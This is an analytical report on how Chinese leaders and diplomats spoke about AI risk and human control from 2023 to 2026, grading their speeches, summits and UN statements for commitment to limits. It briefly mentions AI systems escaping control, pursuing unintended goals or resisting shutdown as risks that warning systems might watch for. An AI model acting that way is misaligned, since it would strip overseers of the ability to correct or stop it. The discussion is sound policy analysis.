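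Judging by the content of the address rather than its date, Li would probably have said much the same if Washington had published nothing that week. Concordia AI found his main messages very similar to those of 2024, when Joe Biden was still president and the American plan did not exist. Kenton Thibaut, also of the Atlantic Council, saw China's announcements as part of a strategy that had been under way for years. American policy had changed much more than China's, which made a familiar Chinese speech sound unusually cooperative.

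China and the United States also differed less on restraint than Li's call for international rules and the American plan's attacks on regulation suggest. Both governments wanted faster progress and more foreign users of their own technology, and Li's proposal did not involve building less AI. They differed mainly in how they presented their offers to other countries. Iria Puyosa of the Atlantic Council expected developing countries to find the American version confrontational because it aims to dominate the market. Li's version is about sharing, which has an obvious appeal to a government that cannot build advanced AI itself.

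### In Tianjin and New York

Li did not warn about AI in his other big speeches to foreign audiences that year. On 25 June, a month before the conference, he spoke in Tianjin at the World Economic Forum's Annual Meeting of the New Champions (2025), often called Summer Davos. The theme was entrepreneurship. AI appears once in the full text of his address, after high-speed trains and electric cars in a list of Chinese successes, where he says it is "empowering thousands of industries". The risk he talks about is that supply chains will break up. He also asks business leaders to urge all sides not to turn trade into a "security issue".

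On 23 September, Li spoke at a meeting on China's Global Development Initiative at the United Nations in New York. AI has a larger part in the full text of that address (2025), where he calls it and big data "a powerful driver of global development". He opposes "putting up walls and barriers" to the flow of technology and wants to close the AI gap between rich and poor countries. He mentions the proposed organisation again and announces an AI+ International Cooperation Initiative. He says that within five years China will set up a funding programme to help developing countries build digital capacity. He does not mention human control or repeat his earlier call for urgent agreement on how to balance development and security.

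Li's silence on the dangers of AI in Tianjin means little, since few politicians would raise them in a speech to investors about entrepreneurship. His silence in New York is harder to explain this way, because he had AI on his agenda and a new organisation to promote, and his audience included many of the governments that would have to agree on any global rules. Two months earlier he had told some of them that the matter was urgent. The New York meeting was about development, and his drafters seem to have kept only the parts of the Shanghai message that suited it.

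Ding's visit to Davos fits the same pattern, because his prepared speech there treated AI purely as an opportunity. In 2024 and 2025, China's top leaders brought up AI's dangers when the event was about governing AI or when somebody asked. The warnings may still be sincere, since every government adapts its speeches to the audience. But the points a government makes to every audience are probably the ones it cares about most. Li argued for open trade or technology flows in all four of his speeches and mentioned AI's risks in only two.

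### Grading the speeches

| Address | How Li presented AI | Dangers of AI he mentioned | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, July 2024 | A driving force of technological revolution | Challenges in law, security, employment and ethics | 1 |
| Tianjin, June 2025 | A Chinese success that helps industry | None | None |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | An engine of growth and a public good | False output, deepfakes, job losses, monopoly | 2 |
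| New York, September 2025 | A driver of development | Unequal access only | None |

The 2024 address stays on step 1 because Li's suggestions are about what "countries should" do. He said China was "ready to work with other countries", but the purpose was to make AI serve development better. The address would have rated higher if he had offered to set up an international mechanism for AI governance.

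In 2025 Li did make an offer when he proposed an organisation, which moves the second address to step 2. Proposing it in public also committed China slightly, since it would have been embarrassing if nobody had joined. But he promised only to host discussions and share technology, and a government that never intended to slow down could have promised the same. Hosting takes money and staff time, but it gives China a headquarters on its own territory and a large say in the agenda.

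Li may have said more about danger in his full remarks in Shanghai than the public record shows. That could make his warning stronger, but it would be unlikely to raise the grade, because a government that had decided to accept a limit would want other countries to know.

Li's promises of money and training in the New York speech fall outside the scale because they are about spreading AI. In the same speech he made a real concession on trade, "solemnly" declaring that China would not seek new special and differential treatment, the easier terms that developing countries can claim, in current or future negotiations at the World Trade Organization. Anyone can check whether China keeps that promise, because Li specified what it would give up and where. He made no comparable promise about AI in any of the four speeches.

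## Chinese delegates at AI summits and the United Nations

Chinese delegates abroad take most of what they say about AI from the Global AI Governance Initiative. Xi announced it in Beijing on 18 October 2023, at a forum on China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Five days later Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, sent the secretary-general a letter asking him to circulate it to the General Assembly (Zhang, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Every Chinese official quoted below who spoke after that date mentioned it.

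### The 2023 Initiative

The English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023) mentions human control once, where it says that "R&D entities" should make AI more predictable and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is more specific than Li Qiang's later remark about AI remaining a tool, because it makes developers responsible. But the *Initiative* does not explain how a developer would prove that it had control, or what a government should do if the developer could not.

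The Initiative comes closest to setting a threshold in the same paragraph, where China calls for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", with different rules for different tiers. Such a system could limit AI if governments banned AI in the top tier. But China did not define the tiers or say what would happen to the riskiest systems, and it did not propose a pause or a cap on the size or ability of models.

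The text devotes more space to access to AI than to control of it. It calls for all countries, whatever their size or social system, to have "equal rights to develop and use AI", and for developing countries to get help and a larger voice. China opposes "exclusive groups" that hold others back, along with "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The last phrase plainly refers to American controls on chip exports, which Washington had tightened the day before Xi's announcement.

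China asks for rules to be made by consensus, with "a gradual approach" and "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". Officials used almost the same words about respect when they described the future WAICO in 2025. The Initiative ends with support for UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI, which is an offer to talk (step 2 on the scale).

### Bletchley, Paris and Delhi

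Two weeks after Xi's announcement, Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening plenary on 1 November 2023. RTHK, Hong Kong's public broadcaster, summarized his message in its headline, *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). Reuters' *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023) reports that Wu offered to help build an international "governance framework", while Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* stresses the Chinese delegation's call for developing countries to be better represented.

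The declaration China signed at Bletchley went further than Chinese leaders usually do in their own speeches. Its signatories said that AI had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", as quoted by the Atlantic Council. Unintentional harm could include AI escaping its developers' control, but it also covers ordinary accidents. Neither Ding nor Li used a word as strong as "catastrophic" in the published English accounts of their speeches. Hosts usually draft these declarations, so China may not have chosen this wording itself, although it accepted it. AI Safety in China counted 28 countries and the European Union as signatories. They resolved to support a network of research on the safety of the most advanced AI and to keep talking, which is again step 2.

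China sent a much more senior official to the AI Action Summit in Paris, but he seems to have said less about danger. Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier and Politburo member, spoke on 10 February 2025 as Xi's special representative, less than three weeks after Ding's appearance at Davos. In Xinhua's official account, *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), he mentions the "opportunities and challenges" of AI but does not identify any challenges. He also invites the world's software developers to a conference in Shanghai later that month.

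Xinhua reports that leaders and representatives in Paris signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but it doesn't list them by country. China signed the statement, while the United States and Britain declined. This made China look more cooperative than either country without restricting its own AI programme, since the statement was not binding.

At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, China's speaker was again a vice minister of science and technology, Chen Jiachang, who addressed the plenary on 19 February 2026. I-AIIG (2026), an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, posted a summary credited to his ministry. In it, Chen says that AI brings opportunities but "also presents risks and challenges that must be navigated together". He then discusses the UN's 2024 resolution on AI capacity, which China wrote, and support for the Global South.

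China, the United States and 84 other countries endorsed the Delhi declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it, only voluntary initiatives. The preamble, published by the AI Impact Summit (2026), is about sharing AI's benefits. The declaration describes security as "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits", which is much the same argument Ding had made for brakes.

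In Delhi, the safety of the most advanced systems came up at a side event, the "Frontier AI Safety Science Dialogue". Wang Jingyu, an assistant researcher at I-AIIG who had joined the Chinese delegation as an expert, took part. Wang's participation shows that China was willing to have the subject discussed, though an assistant researcher cannot make commitments on a government's behalf.

Chinese delegates came to talk less about danger partly because the hosts changed the theme. Britain called its meeting a safety summit, France chose "action" and India chose "impact", so a delegate who followed the theme would talk less about catastrophe in Delhi than at Bletchley.

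### The Security Council debates

The UN Security Council allows a fairer comparison over time because all its meetings on AI have been about peace and security. At the first meeting, on 18 July 2023, Zhang Jun used the strongest language about control in any of these speeches. According to AGORA's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023), an unofficial copy of the official text held in an online archive of AI policy documents, Zhang said AI must not become "a runaway wild horse". He said countries must prevent "risks beyond human control" and make sure people can "press the stop button at critical moments". Xinhua's *UN envoy calls for AI balance of power* (2023) confirms the speaker and date, and reports that he called AI a "double edged sword".

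A stop button halts an existing system, so Zhang was not proposing a pause in development. He came closer to proposing one when he said that leading technology companies should "avoid developing or using risky technologies that may have serious negative consequences". No later speaker suggested leaving a dangerous technology unbuilt. Zhang's recommendation would be a real limit if China enforced it on its own companies, but he addressed companies in general and did not say who would decide which technologies were too risky. He also promised that China would "continue to prioritize development".

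The Initiative came out three months after this speech. It keeps the principle of human control but leaves out the stop button and the advice to avoid risky technologies. Xi's text outranks an ambassador's remarks, so the milder Initiative is the better guide to policy.

Fu Cong, Zhang's successor, spoke at the UN Security Council's meeting of 19 December 2024. The Council keeps its own record of each meeting, so the English quoted here doesn't come from Chinese translators. Fu also called AI a double-edged sword, and he wanted it to be "genuinely safe, reliable, fair and under control". He referred to human control only when discussing weapons. South Korea's representative had told the same meeting that threats could come from "AI being out of human control" as well as from people who abuse it. Fu did not address that distinction.

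Fu did cite an agreement. Xi and Joe Biden, then the US president, had met in Lima the month before and affirmed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. No other speaker came as close to step 4, an agreed international limit. The agreement still falls short because it was a statement by two leaders, with no treaty or inspections behind it, and it covers only one use of AI, leaving both countries free to develop the technology. It was probably also easy to make, since neither government is likely to have wanted a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

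Right after his account of Lima, Fu said that people should not "allow fear to paralyse our progress". He may have meant progress in diplomacy, but if he meant progress in AI, he was arguing against restraint.

Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, represented China at the Security Council's high-level meeting on 24 September 2025, the day after Li Qiang spoke on development elsewhere at the UN. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), he said that countries had to keep strictly to a "bottom line" of using AI peacefully and keeping it secure and controllable. In Chinese official language, a "bottom line" is a minimum that nobody may breach, but Ma did not describe what a breach would look like. Because he was speaking of all countries, his statement stays on step 1.

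### The UN Global Dialogue

The next day Ma spoke again in New York, at the launch of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to every member state. The ministry published the full speech as *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025). The word "risk" does not appear in it, which is better evidence that Ma did not discuss risk than its absence from a readout would be. Ma set out five principles, beginning with the equality of states. He called on countries to resist "the overstretching of the national security concept", a standard Chinese complaint about American trade restrictions, and to stop AI from becoming "an instrument of hegemony".

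The Dialogue held its first full meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, spoke on the first day. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' readout, *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), he calls for an AI future that is "inclusive, open, sustainable, just, secure, and reliable". He defines digital sovereignty as the right of countries to choose their AI products "without being coerced into taking sides". The readout does not mention AI escaping human control, but his assigned theme was "Bridging AI Divides", and another Chinese delegate may have raised the subject during the meeting.

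### A steady line with fewer warnings

| Date and place | Speaker and rank | Words on danger | Text China signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, Security Council | Zhang Jun, ambassador | "runaway wild horse", "stop button" | None |
| November 2023, Bletchley | Wu Zhaohui, vice minister | Humans must control AI (RTHK's headline) | Bletchley Declaration |
| December 2024, Security Council | Fu Cong, ambassador | "double-edged sword" | None |
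| February 2025, Paris | Zhang Guoqing, vice premier | "challenges" | Paris statement |
| 24 September 2025, Security Council | Ma Zhaoxu, vice minister | "bottom line" of controllability | None |
| 25 September 2025, New York | Ma Zhaoxu, vice minister | AI as a tool of hegemony | None |
| February 2026, Delhi | Chen Jiachang, vice minister | "risks and challenges" | Delhi declaration |
| July 2026, Geneva | Jia Guide, ambassador | None in the readout | None in the readout |

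China's diplomatic demands hardly changed in three years. In July 2023 Zhang Jun asked for a central UN role, equal access for developing countries and an end to "exclusive small clubs". Fu objected to "small enclaves with high walls", and Ma said that AI governance must not become "the exclusive purview of wealthy nations". The wording on the UN did become firmer. By December 2024 Fu wanted the UN to be "the main channel" for governing AI, and Chinese diplomats have repeated the phrase since, including at a Vienna event on AI and energy use reported in Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026).

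The warnings about control became rarer and vaguer even as AI improved, and the most vivid language is in the earliest speeches. The evidence is patchy, since several of the later texts are short summaries and the later summits had more optimistic themes. But the three Security Council speeches show the same decline, and their subject hardly changed. Xi named loss of control in Shanghai later in July 2026, so the leadership was still thinking about it, but its diplomats abroad were evidently under no instruction to emphasize the risk.

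No speaker named a level of capability at which development should stop, or offered to pause if others did.

### Why China prefers the UN

China says it takes AI governance to the UN for legitimacy. Fu argued that a handful of countries should not write rules for everyone else. Only 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, whereas Geneva was the first meeting on AI governance for all UN members, as the European Union noted with approval in *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Wide agreement also matters in practice, because if only some countries accept a limit on AI, developers can move to the others.

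China has reason to distrust rules made by a few powers. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on most nuclear tests and then invited other countries to join. China, which had not yet tested a bomb, denounced the treaty as an attempt to preserve the three countries' nuclear monopoly. It uses the same reasoning when it complains about AI "clubs".

But China acts outside the UN when it wants something. Xi dealt directly with Biden on nuclear weapons, and China founded WAICO with 29 signatories, compared with the UN's 193 members. An agreement between China and the United States would cover most of the companies that can train the most capable models, and other countries could join later. If China were eager for limits, it could propose such an agreement and still take the result to the UN.

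This suggests a less flattering explanation, that China likes the UN because it is slow. Almost 200 governments would have to agree, and under the Initiative they would proceed gradually and respect each other's differences. The Global Dialogue held its first full meeting more than nine months after its launch, and that meeting was only for discussion. Such a slow process would suit a government that wanted to sound cooperative while its companies kept building AI.

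This explanation doesn't account for China favouring the UN on most subjects, including many where it has nothing to delay. China has a veto in the Security Council and many friends among developing countries in the General Assembly, so it has more influence there than at a summit with a Western host. It also attended the Bletchley summit and signed the declaration. At the Security Council's December 2024 meeting, Russia's ambassador said that the Council was not "the appropriate platform" for AI. China has taken the opposite view: Zhang Jun suggested that the Council study AI in conflicts, and Ma called it "duty-bound" to help govern the technology. The Council has only 15 members and can bind every country in the UN, so a government interested only in delay would have sided with Russia, although China risked little by disagreeing because it can veto the Council's resolutions.

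China probably does sincerely prefer the UN, as much for influence as for fairness, but this preference also delays any limit on AI for years. Its proposals at the UN are a better test of its intentions. The resolution it wrote for the General Assembly was about capacity-building, and none of its speakers at these meetings offered a draft that would limit anyone's AI. Without such a draft, further appeals to the UN, such as the Foreign Ministry's in December 2026, are weak evidence that China would accept a limit.

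## Xi Jinping at the World AI Conference, July 2026

Xi Jinping gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, a role Premier Li Qiang had filled in the two previous years. Xi had never attended the conference before, according to *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026). The leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand attended the speech, as did UN Secretary-General António Guterres. In the Sinica Podcast episode *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026), host Kaiser Kuo called the speech Xi's most extensive public statement on AI "by some distance".

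The government published the full speech in Chinese and English. Of the roughly 1,350 words in the English text, about 190 concern risk and control, about 215 concern growth, and about 375 concern other countries' access to AI and China's contributions. Most of the rest is history, culture and courtesy. Risk takes up about a seventh of the speech, compared with a twentieth of the official summary of Li's 2024 address, although a summary may not keep the proportions of the original. Xi also gave risk a more prominent position, making it the second of his four points and returning to it just before the end.

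### The four points

Xi began by crediting the scholars who proposed the idea of AI at Dartmouth, in the United States, seventy years earlier. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Matt Sheehan (2026) was surprised by the reference and doubted that Xi would have included it if US-China relations had been more openly hostile. Xi then asked four questions, beginning with "How to get along with thinking machines?", and made four points about what "all countries should" do.

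Xi first called AI a new engine of the world economy and urged countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" by encouraging open source and using AI in every industry. Analysts were listening for any change on open models. Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) reported that Xi vowed to challenge American dominance by releasing them, but the text of his speech contains only one line in favour of open source and no such vow. Sheehan considered this line a restatement of existing policy and had expected a stronger one if the government were fully committed. Support for open source still matters to the question of control, because no government can recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

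Xi's second point was about risk. His third was that AI should not erode the world's cultural diversity and that "humanity's common values" should shape AI's values. Sheehan thinks many smaller countries fear this erosion, though the point may sound like padding to an American audience.

Xi ended with global governance. He wanted countries to coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards and to agree on a framework "at an early date". He said the United Nations had an "important role", while his own diplomats go further and call it the main channel. He also warned against a "new historical injustice" in AI. Sheehan connects this to the official account of China's "Century of Humiliation", in which foreign powers could victimise the country largely because it had missed the Industrial Revolution. Xi was talking about developing countries in general, but a government that explains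 its own history this way has a strong reason not to pause AI development.

### The safety passage

In a short paragraph on risk, Xi says that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity", much as Li had, and then names two kinds of risk, several systems for dealing with them and the result he wants. Chinese officials reuse these phrases, so the table gives the original wording, along with phrases from later in the speech.

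| Official English | Chinese | Closer to the Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| "inherent and secondary risks" | 内生和衍生风险 | Risks that arise within AI and risks that follow from it |
| "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" | 法律法规、技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系 | Much the same |
| "strengthen the line of security" | 筑牢安全底线 | Build a solid *anquan* bottom line |
| "ensure that AI is always under human control" | 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 | The same |
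| "overstretching the national security concept" | 泛化国家安全概念 | Applying the idea of national security too widely |
| "gallops with both speed and stability" | 既跑得快又跑得稳 | Runs both fast and steadily |
| "forestall loss of control" | 防范失控 | Guard against loss of control |

The distinction between inherent and secondary risks is fairly new, and Sheehan traces its prominence to the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2025. In the framework, inherent risks include flaws in models and algorithms and poor training data. Secondary risks come from the technology's use and misuse, and the framework says misuse could even lead to catastrophe. Rebecca Arcesati, in the DigiChina forum, sees the distinction as a possible sign that Xi worries about safety flaws in the design of models. Inherent risks could include an AI system pursuing goals its makers never intended, since that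 would be a flaw in the model. They also include a chatbot giving wrong answers because its data were bad, so listeners can't tell from the term alone which of these Xi had in mind.

Xi then says countries need laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The English version reads "we should put in place" these systems, but the Chinese verb (推动构建) is less definite and means to promote their construction. Xi does not say what a warning system would look for. For advanced AI, it might watch for models that resist shutdown or help people make weapons. Sheehan advises safety researchers not to read too much into these terms, because China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mainly with text or images that break the state's rules, with some attention to data, cybersecurity and tampering with models.

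Sheehan believes the phrase about human control first appeared in 2021, in a set of ethical norms from an expert committee that advises the science ministry. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative adopted it in 2023 and applied it to the organisations that develop AI. In the 2026 speech, Xi applied it to countries in general and did not say which company or agency would have to prove that it had control.

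### The objection to "overstretching"

In the same paragraph, Xi said that countries should "jointly oppose" overstretching the concept of national security in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. He named no country. The United States justifies its limits on advanced chip sales to China on national security grounds, and Chinese officials answer that Washington applies the term to ordinary commerce. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) describes Xi's line as a longstanding Chinese complaint. Sheehan calls it a "not too subtle dig at the US", and *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) also interprets it as a criticism of US export controls.

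The move from AI safety to trade policy is less abrupt in Chinese, because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The word describes safe AI at the start of the paragraph and is part of "national security" at the end. Xi could therefore present the export controls as a second *anquan* problem, caused by the United States.

Like Li's complaint about monopoly, the objection is compatible with a limit that binds every country equally, but it gives Chinese negotiators a reason to reject any limit that leaves the United States ahead. MIRI's July memo quotes the paragraph through "always under human control" and stops just before the objection.

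China was also considering export controls. In the week after the speech, Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) reported that regulators were consulting Chinese companies about tighter controls on advanced technology, including AI. If China restricts foreign access to its best models on security grounds, other countries can make the same complaint about China that Xi made about others.

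### The steed

On China's own record, Xi said that the country was improving its laws, policies and ethical principles so that "this fine steed of AI gallops with both speed and stability". The Chinese word for the steed is *qianlima* (千里马), a legendary horse prized for its speed, which can run a thousand *li*, about 500 kilometres, in a day.

Three years earlier, Zhang Jun had warned the UN Security Council about a "runaway wild horse" and wanted people to have a stop button. Xi's horse has a rider and is supposed to run. Like Ding's car with good brakes, the image suggests that a country can have both safety and speed, and Xi did not say which should take priority if they conflict. A good rider slows down on rough ground, but the word Xi used for the second quality, *wen* (稳), means steady, which does not necessarily mean slow.

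Trivium China sees more caution in the speech. It thinks Xi values stability over near-term gains and long-term development over "a sprint race to build the most advanced frontier model". It says these priorities would explain China's tighter regulation, its willingness to slow the release of models and its hard line on importing Nvidia's chips. This interpretation is plausible, but it rests more on those policies than on anything Xi said in Shanghai. China could also be refusing Nvidia's chips to help its own chipmakers, and prioritizing long-term development doesn't commit it to limiting the pace of AI development.

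### "Forestall loss of control"

Xi introduced his closing warning with the old saying that "a man of wisdom adapts to changes", which Sheehan found striking. He tentatively suggests Xi meant that his policies were the current plan and that China must be ready to change them if the technology changes. This might eventually justify closing off the most capable open models, but it would equally justify loosening a rule that had held Chinese companies back.

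Xi then delivered the sentence that safety researchers noticed most. In the official English, with AI advancing "at a staggering speed", the world must make its oversight "precise and effective, and constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In the Chinese, Xi links the parts more tightly, saying that the faster AI develops, the more firmly people must fix its direction, the more exactly they must judge the degree of regulation (尺度), and the more promptly they must improve measures against loss of control.

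Xi treats the speed of AI development as a fact to which safeguards must adjust. He does not say in this sentence that development should wait if safeguards fall behind. The Chinese wording on regulation is also less strict than "precise and effective" suggests, since judging the degree exactly means avoiding too much regulation as well as too little.

This was Xi's first known public use of "loss of control" (*shikong*, 失控) for AI in particular, and analysts disagree about how much he meant by it. MIRI writes that he "warned that AI could escape human control". That is a natural reading, since the speech also calls for permanent human control, but Sheehan points out that Chinese officials have used *shikong* for industrial systems that go wrong. Arcesati cites *Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans*, an essay published that week in the Party's main theoretical journal. If the essay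 reflects the leadership's thinking, she writes, "human control" also means preserving people's judgment and power as they come to rely on machines. A society could lose control in that sense even if its AI systems always followed instructions.

Nine days earlier, Xi had told China's own scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", as quoted in Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), so he was not just telling foreigners what they wanted to hear. Sheehan expects Chinese officials and researchers to cite Xi's words in arguments over regulation and in grant applications, which could help those who work on preventing loss of control.

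### What Xi promised

Xi made three promises for the next five years, all of them to other countries:

- China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars.
- It will build centres for cooperation on AI applications with six international groupings: BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, and the main regional bodies of Southeast Asia, the Arab world, Africa, and Latin America and the Caribbean.
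- It will enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese system that uses AI to warn of dangerous weather.

None of these pledges limits what China may develop, and they are modest. Sheehan thinks each of the 5,000 training places is for one person, so 100 countries sharing them equally could each send ten people a year. He suspects that China will follow through less than it did on the Belt and Road programme, because its economy has slowed and government revenue has shrunk. Xi gave no numbers for how China will keep AI under control, but anyone will be able to check in 2031 whether it has delivered the training places and weather systems he promised.

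He also presented WAICO, the new cooperation organisation, which he called "an important milestone in the history of AI development". Representatives of 29 countries had signed the founding agreement in Shanghai the day before, with Foreign Minister Wang Yi signing for China. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. No major Western democracy joined. At least five more countries signed on 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

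Under the agreement, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation that promotes cooperation and global governance, "ensuring that AI is beneficial, safe and fair". Xi had called for AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe, and fair direction" at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in late 2025, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reported. According to the chair's statement, issued on the conference's opening day and published by People's Daily, WAICO is to help countries of the Global South speed up AI development (加快人工智能发展), catch up with the technological revolution and become better at innovating with AI, applying it and governing it. Its principles include respect for each member's sovereignty, and any country may join. These descriptions do not mention inspections or limits on what members may build.

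Guterres told the conference that WAICO was a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). George Chen of The Asia Group told Ng and Chan that it was China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. Both could be right. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin concludes that China intends WAICO to compete with other bodies, but that its work on training and access closely matches what the UN wants to fund. He recommends that outsiders engage with it. WAICO had yet to publish a programme of work, and Thome wrote in August that little was known about it.

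### How others read the speech

Chinese experts on state television praised the breadth of Xi's speech and said little about danger. In CCTV's *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026), Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said that Xi had placed AI within the history of human development and responded to Western accounts of a race between China and the United States. Huo Fupeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, said that countries urgently needed to decide together on a direction for AI, and that governance had to speed up along with the use of AI. Yao Xu of Fudan University thought that global governance was moving from numerous initiatives to practical cooperation.

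Xue chairs the committee whose 2021 norms introduced the phrase "human control", but the remarks CCTV broadcast from him are about history, inclusion and development. The editors may have cut other remarks, and the narrator does repeat Xi's line on loss of control. But a domestic viewer would have come away thinking the speech was mostly about China's generosity and leadership.

Foreign specialists paid more attention to safety and disagreed about it. Paul Triolo, who attended the conference, calls Xi's reference to safety "groundbreaking" and writes that it shows outsiders should take China's growing community of safety researchers seriously. He quotes a leading safety researcher who joked that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". Graylin, writing in the same collection, reports that people close to China's regulators still define safety as security and control of information,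 and that loss of control over AI is largely absent from Chinese AI companies' priorities. He expects proposals based on loss-of-control scenarios to make little progress, and thinks cooperation against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI is more likely to succeed.

Triolo and Graylin were mostly observing different people. Triolo's evidence comes from Xi and from research institutes, while Graylin's comes from companies and from unnamed contacts near the regulators. Graylin's findings show that in July 2026 Xi's warning had not yet changed how most Chinese companies worked. They don't show that Xi was insincere, because a leader can mention a danger months before his officials act on it. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, in the DigiChina forum, expected company practices to change soon, with more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

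### Step 2, with a case for step 3

The safety passage is on step 1 of the scale because Xi said what all countries should do. His closing offer to "work with all parties" on the challenges of AI, together with the founding of WAICO, moves the speech as a whole to step 2. China has now spent money and diplomatic effort on an organisation that Li had only proposed a year earlier. But it did so mainly to spread AI, so this is weak evidence of whether it would accept a limit.

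The speech arguably reaches step 3, because Xi, speaking for China, said it was "continuously improving" its laws to keep AI controllable, and a promise of regulation carries more weight from the general secretary than from a spokesperson. But he announced no rule and, like Ding at Davos, was describing work already under way. If Schaefer's prediction comes true, the new rules will merit step 3. The closest Xi came to steps 4 and 5 was asking for a "consensus-based" global framework, without saying what it should forbid or what China would give up to get it.

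The chair's statement went slightly further than Xi on the companies that build the strongest models. It repeats his phrase about human control word for word, then says that the world's leading AI companies should take a prudent attitude to research and fit their models with "necessary guardrails" (必要护栏). This appears in a paragraph about threats to banks, power grids and other infrastructure, and may have been written mainly with American companies in mind. The same passage still calls on companies to push their research forward (*tuijin*, 推进).

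## Xi Jinping's words on AI at his 2026 meetings with Donald Trump

Ten weeks after his keynote in Shanghai, Xi Jinping said at the White House that China and the United States had a duty to keep AI under human control. His host, Donald Trump, was the one leader who could match any limit on AI that China accepted. The two governments also agreed at that meeting to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Xi repeated his point about human control to Trump in Shenzhen in November.

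The two governments had discussed AI before the Washington meeting. Biden's officials held one round of AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024. When Trump visited Beijing two years later, he and Xi agreed that their governments would talk about AI, according to Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also discussed AI during trade talks in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent worked on the incident channel that weekend. Officials had therefore probably settled most of the AI agreement before Xi arrived on 23 September.

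### One sentence at the White House

Xi devoted one sentence to AI in his remarks at the welcoming ceremony on 24 September. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, published the full Chinese text. In a close translation, he said that both countries are major AI powers and have the ability and the responsibility to develop AI well and control it well (发展好、管控好), so that its development always stays under human control and benefits the people.

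The English that reached foreign readers is a little softer than the Chinese. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) quotes Xi as saying the two countries should "develop and manage AI for good". The Chinese verb *guankong* (管控) combines "manage" with "control", and officials use it for things that could get out of control, such as border disputes. The official English of Xi's Shanghai keynote made him sound more worried about safety than the Chinese did, but this translation makes him sound less worried, so translators do not always exaggerate his concern.

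Xi also said that people must control the *development* of AI, whereas in Shanghai he had spoken of controlling AI itself. He probably chose this wording more for its rhythm than for its literal meaning. "Under human control" and "benefits the people" are a matched pair of four-character phrases (受控于人、造福于民), and he did not return to the distinction. Taken literally, the wording is closer to restraint, since a government that controls development could decide to slow it.

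The sentence comes in a paragraph about cooperation, between a request that the United States treat Chinese companies fairly and an offer to work together against drugs and add direct flights. In the next paragraph, Xi says that competition between the two countries should have boundaries and should resemble a race in which each runner spurs the other on, rather than a fight that one side must lose. He was describing the relationship in general, but many people fear a race in AI because a developer trying to stay ahead has a reason to cut short its safety tests. Ding Xuexiang had warned about that kind of competition at Davos.

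Trump had already posted on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times took to mean that he would go on opposing guardrails. The Business Times wrote that Xi, by contrast, had shown "some openness to setting boundaries". That is fair if the stress is on "some", since Xi did not say what the boundaries might be. In his sentence, Xi named China as one of two countries with a duty. This is more specific than the "all countries should" of his keynote, but it does not commit China to any action.

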